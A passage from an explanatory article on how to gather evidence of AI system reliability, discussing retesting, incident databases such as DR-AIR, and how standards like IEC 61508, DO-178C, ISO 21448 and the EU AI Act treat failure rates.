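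Evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested. Pan and colleagues advise engineers to record every change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow, and to retest whatever the change affects. This works well for a component with a narrow job, such as a currency converter, but is harder when the instructions change, because that may affect the whole system.

Evidence can also expire even if nobody has changed the system. For example, an annual retest would have missed the surge in sepsis alerts when COVID-19 patients arrived. The case therefore needs a measure that operators watch continuously and a threshold at which they stop relying on the old evidence.

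Pan and colleagues recommend writing the case before giving a system more autonomy, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions until the system's controls have worked in real use. Requiring approval limits the damage while evidence accumulates, but it doesn't provide evidence about how the system would behave without approval, since people will have stopped some of its mistakes.

### Why lists of incidents give no failure rates

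Incident reports are the most visible evidence of AI failures, but a single incident doesn't show how often a system fails. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 tribunal case over wrong information that Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares. If the chatbot made such a mistake in one of every 100 conversations about fares, the airline had a serious problem, but at a rate of one in ten million, the chatbot was more reliable than most human staff are likely to be.

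Raw incident counts are as misleading as raw disengagement counts, because products differ in how much people use them. Even a comparison adjusted for use is reliable only if people report the same share of failures for every product, and they may report a larger share for a famous product because it attracts more attention.

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for not estimating probabilities from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports: nobody knows how many systems are in use, and many incidents may go unreported. In a cleaned set of 126 incidents up to October 2021, researchers classed 72 as reliability problems, and 29 of those (about 40 per cent) involved deaths or injuries. That share can't be applied to AI failures in general, because journalists are more likely to report failures that hurt someone.

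Such lists can still help engineers find causes and decide what to test, even though the lists don't show how often each cause occurs. Zheng and colleagues report that bias, inaccuracy, prediction errors and deliberate attacks were among the common causes.

The cleaned incidents are part of DR-AIR, a free public repository that Zheng and colleagues set up because companies often keep their reliability data private. It also holds:

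- the California disengagement records, with monthly mileage;
- two years of collisions involving driverless cars, which identify the manufacturer but not the individual car;
- the records of the image classifier under attack and of the simulated car modules described earlier;
- 252 results from an experiment on two classification methods, which varied how evenly the training and test examples were spread across three classes.

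The road data come closest to what is needed to estimate reliability, because they include both events and exposure. DR-AIR has no records of gradual decline, in which a system gets worse without a clear moment of failure, and it mostly covers software rather than hardware.

It also has no records from language-model agents. Pan and colleagues call for a repository that links each agent failure to the amount of use, the software version, and the tools, memory and settings involved. Without the version, researchers could not tell whether one system was improving or had been replaced by another. Collecting these records would require cooperation from the companies that run the agents, whose logs may contain private information about users.

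### How standards draw the line

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, treats software failures as systematic, meaning that they come from mistakes in specification or design and not from random wear. It nevertheless sets numerical targets for the whole safety function, at four safety integrity levels. An advisory annex to its 2010 edition lists how much failure-free use would support each level for existing software. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the figures, which at 95 per cent confidence are:

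| Level | Allowed failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Allowed dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

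Each entry comes from applying the 3/n rule to the strictest end of the range. A company could plausibly collect 3,000 graded demands for an AI system that acts only in emergencies. Almost no system whose failures matter that much could accumulate three billion hours on one unchanged version.

For new software, the standard mainly recommends development practices that become stricter at each level. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that, by 2011, its users still had not agreed on what following those practices shows about a finished system. They argued that good practice is evidence that a program may have no faults, which is different from evidence that its failure rate is below a certain figure. This distinction is a problem for a trained model, because everyone expects it to make some errors and so no one can claim it is free of faults.

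DO-178C, the equivalent guidance for aircraft software, also grades software by how serious a failure would be. But Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, and they support this position. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who reject probabilities still have to argue that their preferred practices make accidents rare enough, which is itself a claim about probability.

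Other rules deal more directly with systems that can fail without a coding mistake. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but does not perform well enough, such as a camera system failing to recognise an unusual object. Pan and colleagues cite it as a caveat on counting disengagements as failures.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and their providers to monitor them after release. It sets no general maximum failure rate, so providers have to decide and justify what level of accuracy is appropriate for each use.

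In the United States, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration lets developers of AI medical devices have planned changes authorised in advance. A developer describes the changes and how it will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The plan establishes which evidence the developer must renew, but it does not reduce the number of cases needed to show that the new version rarely fails.
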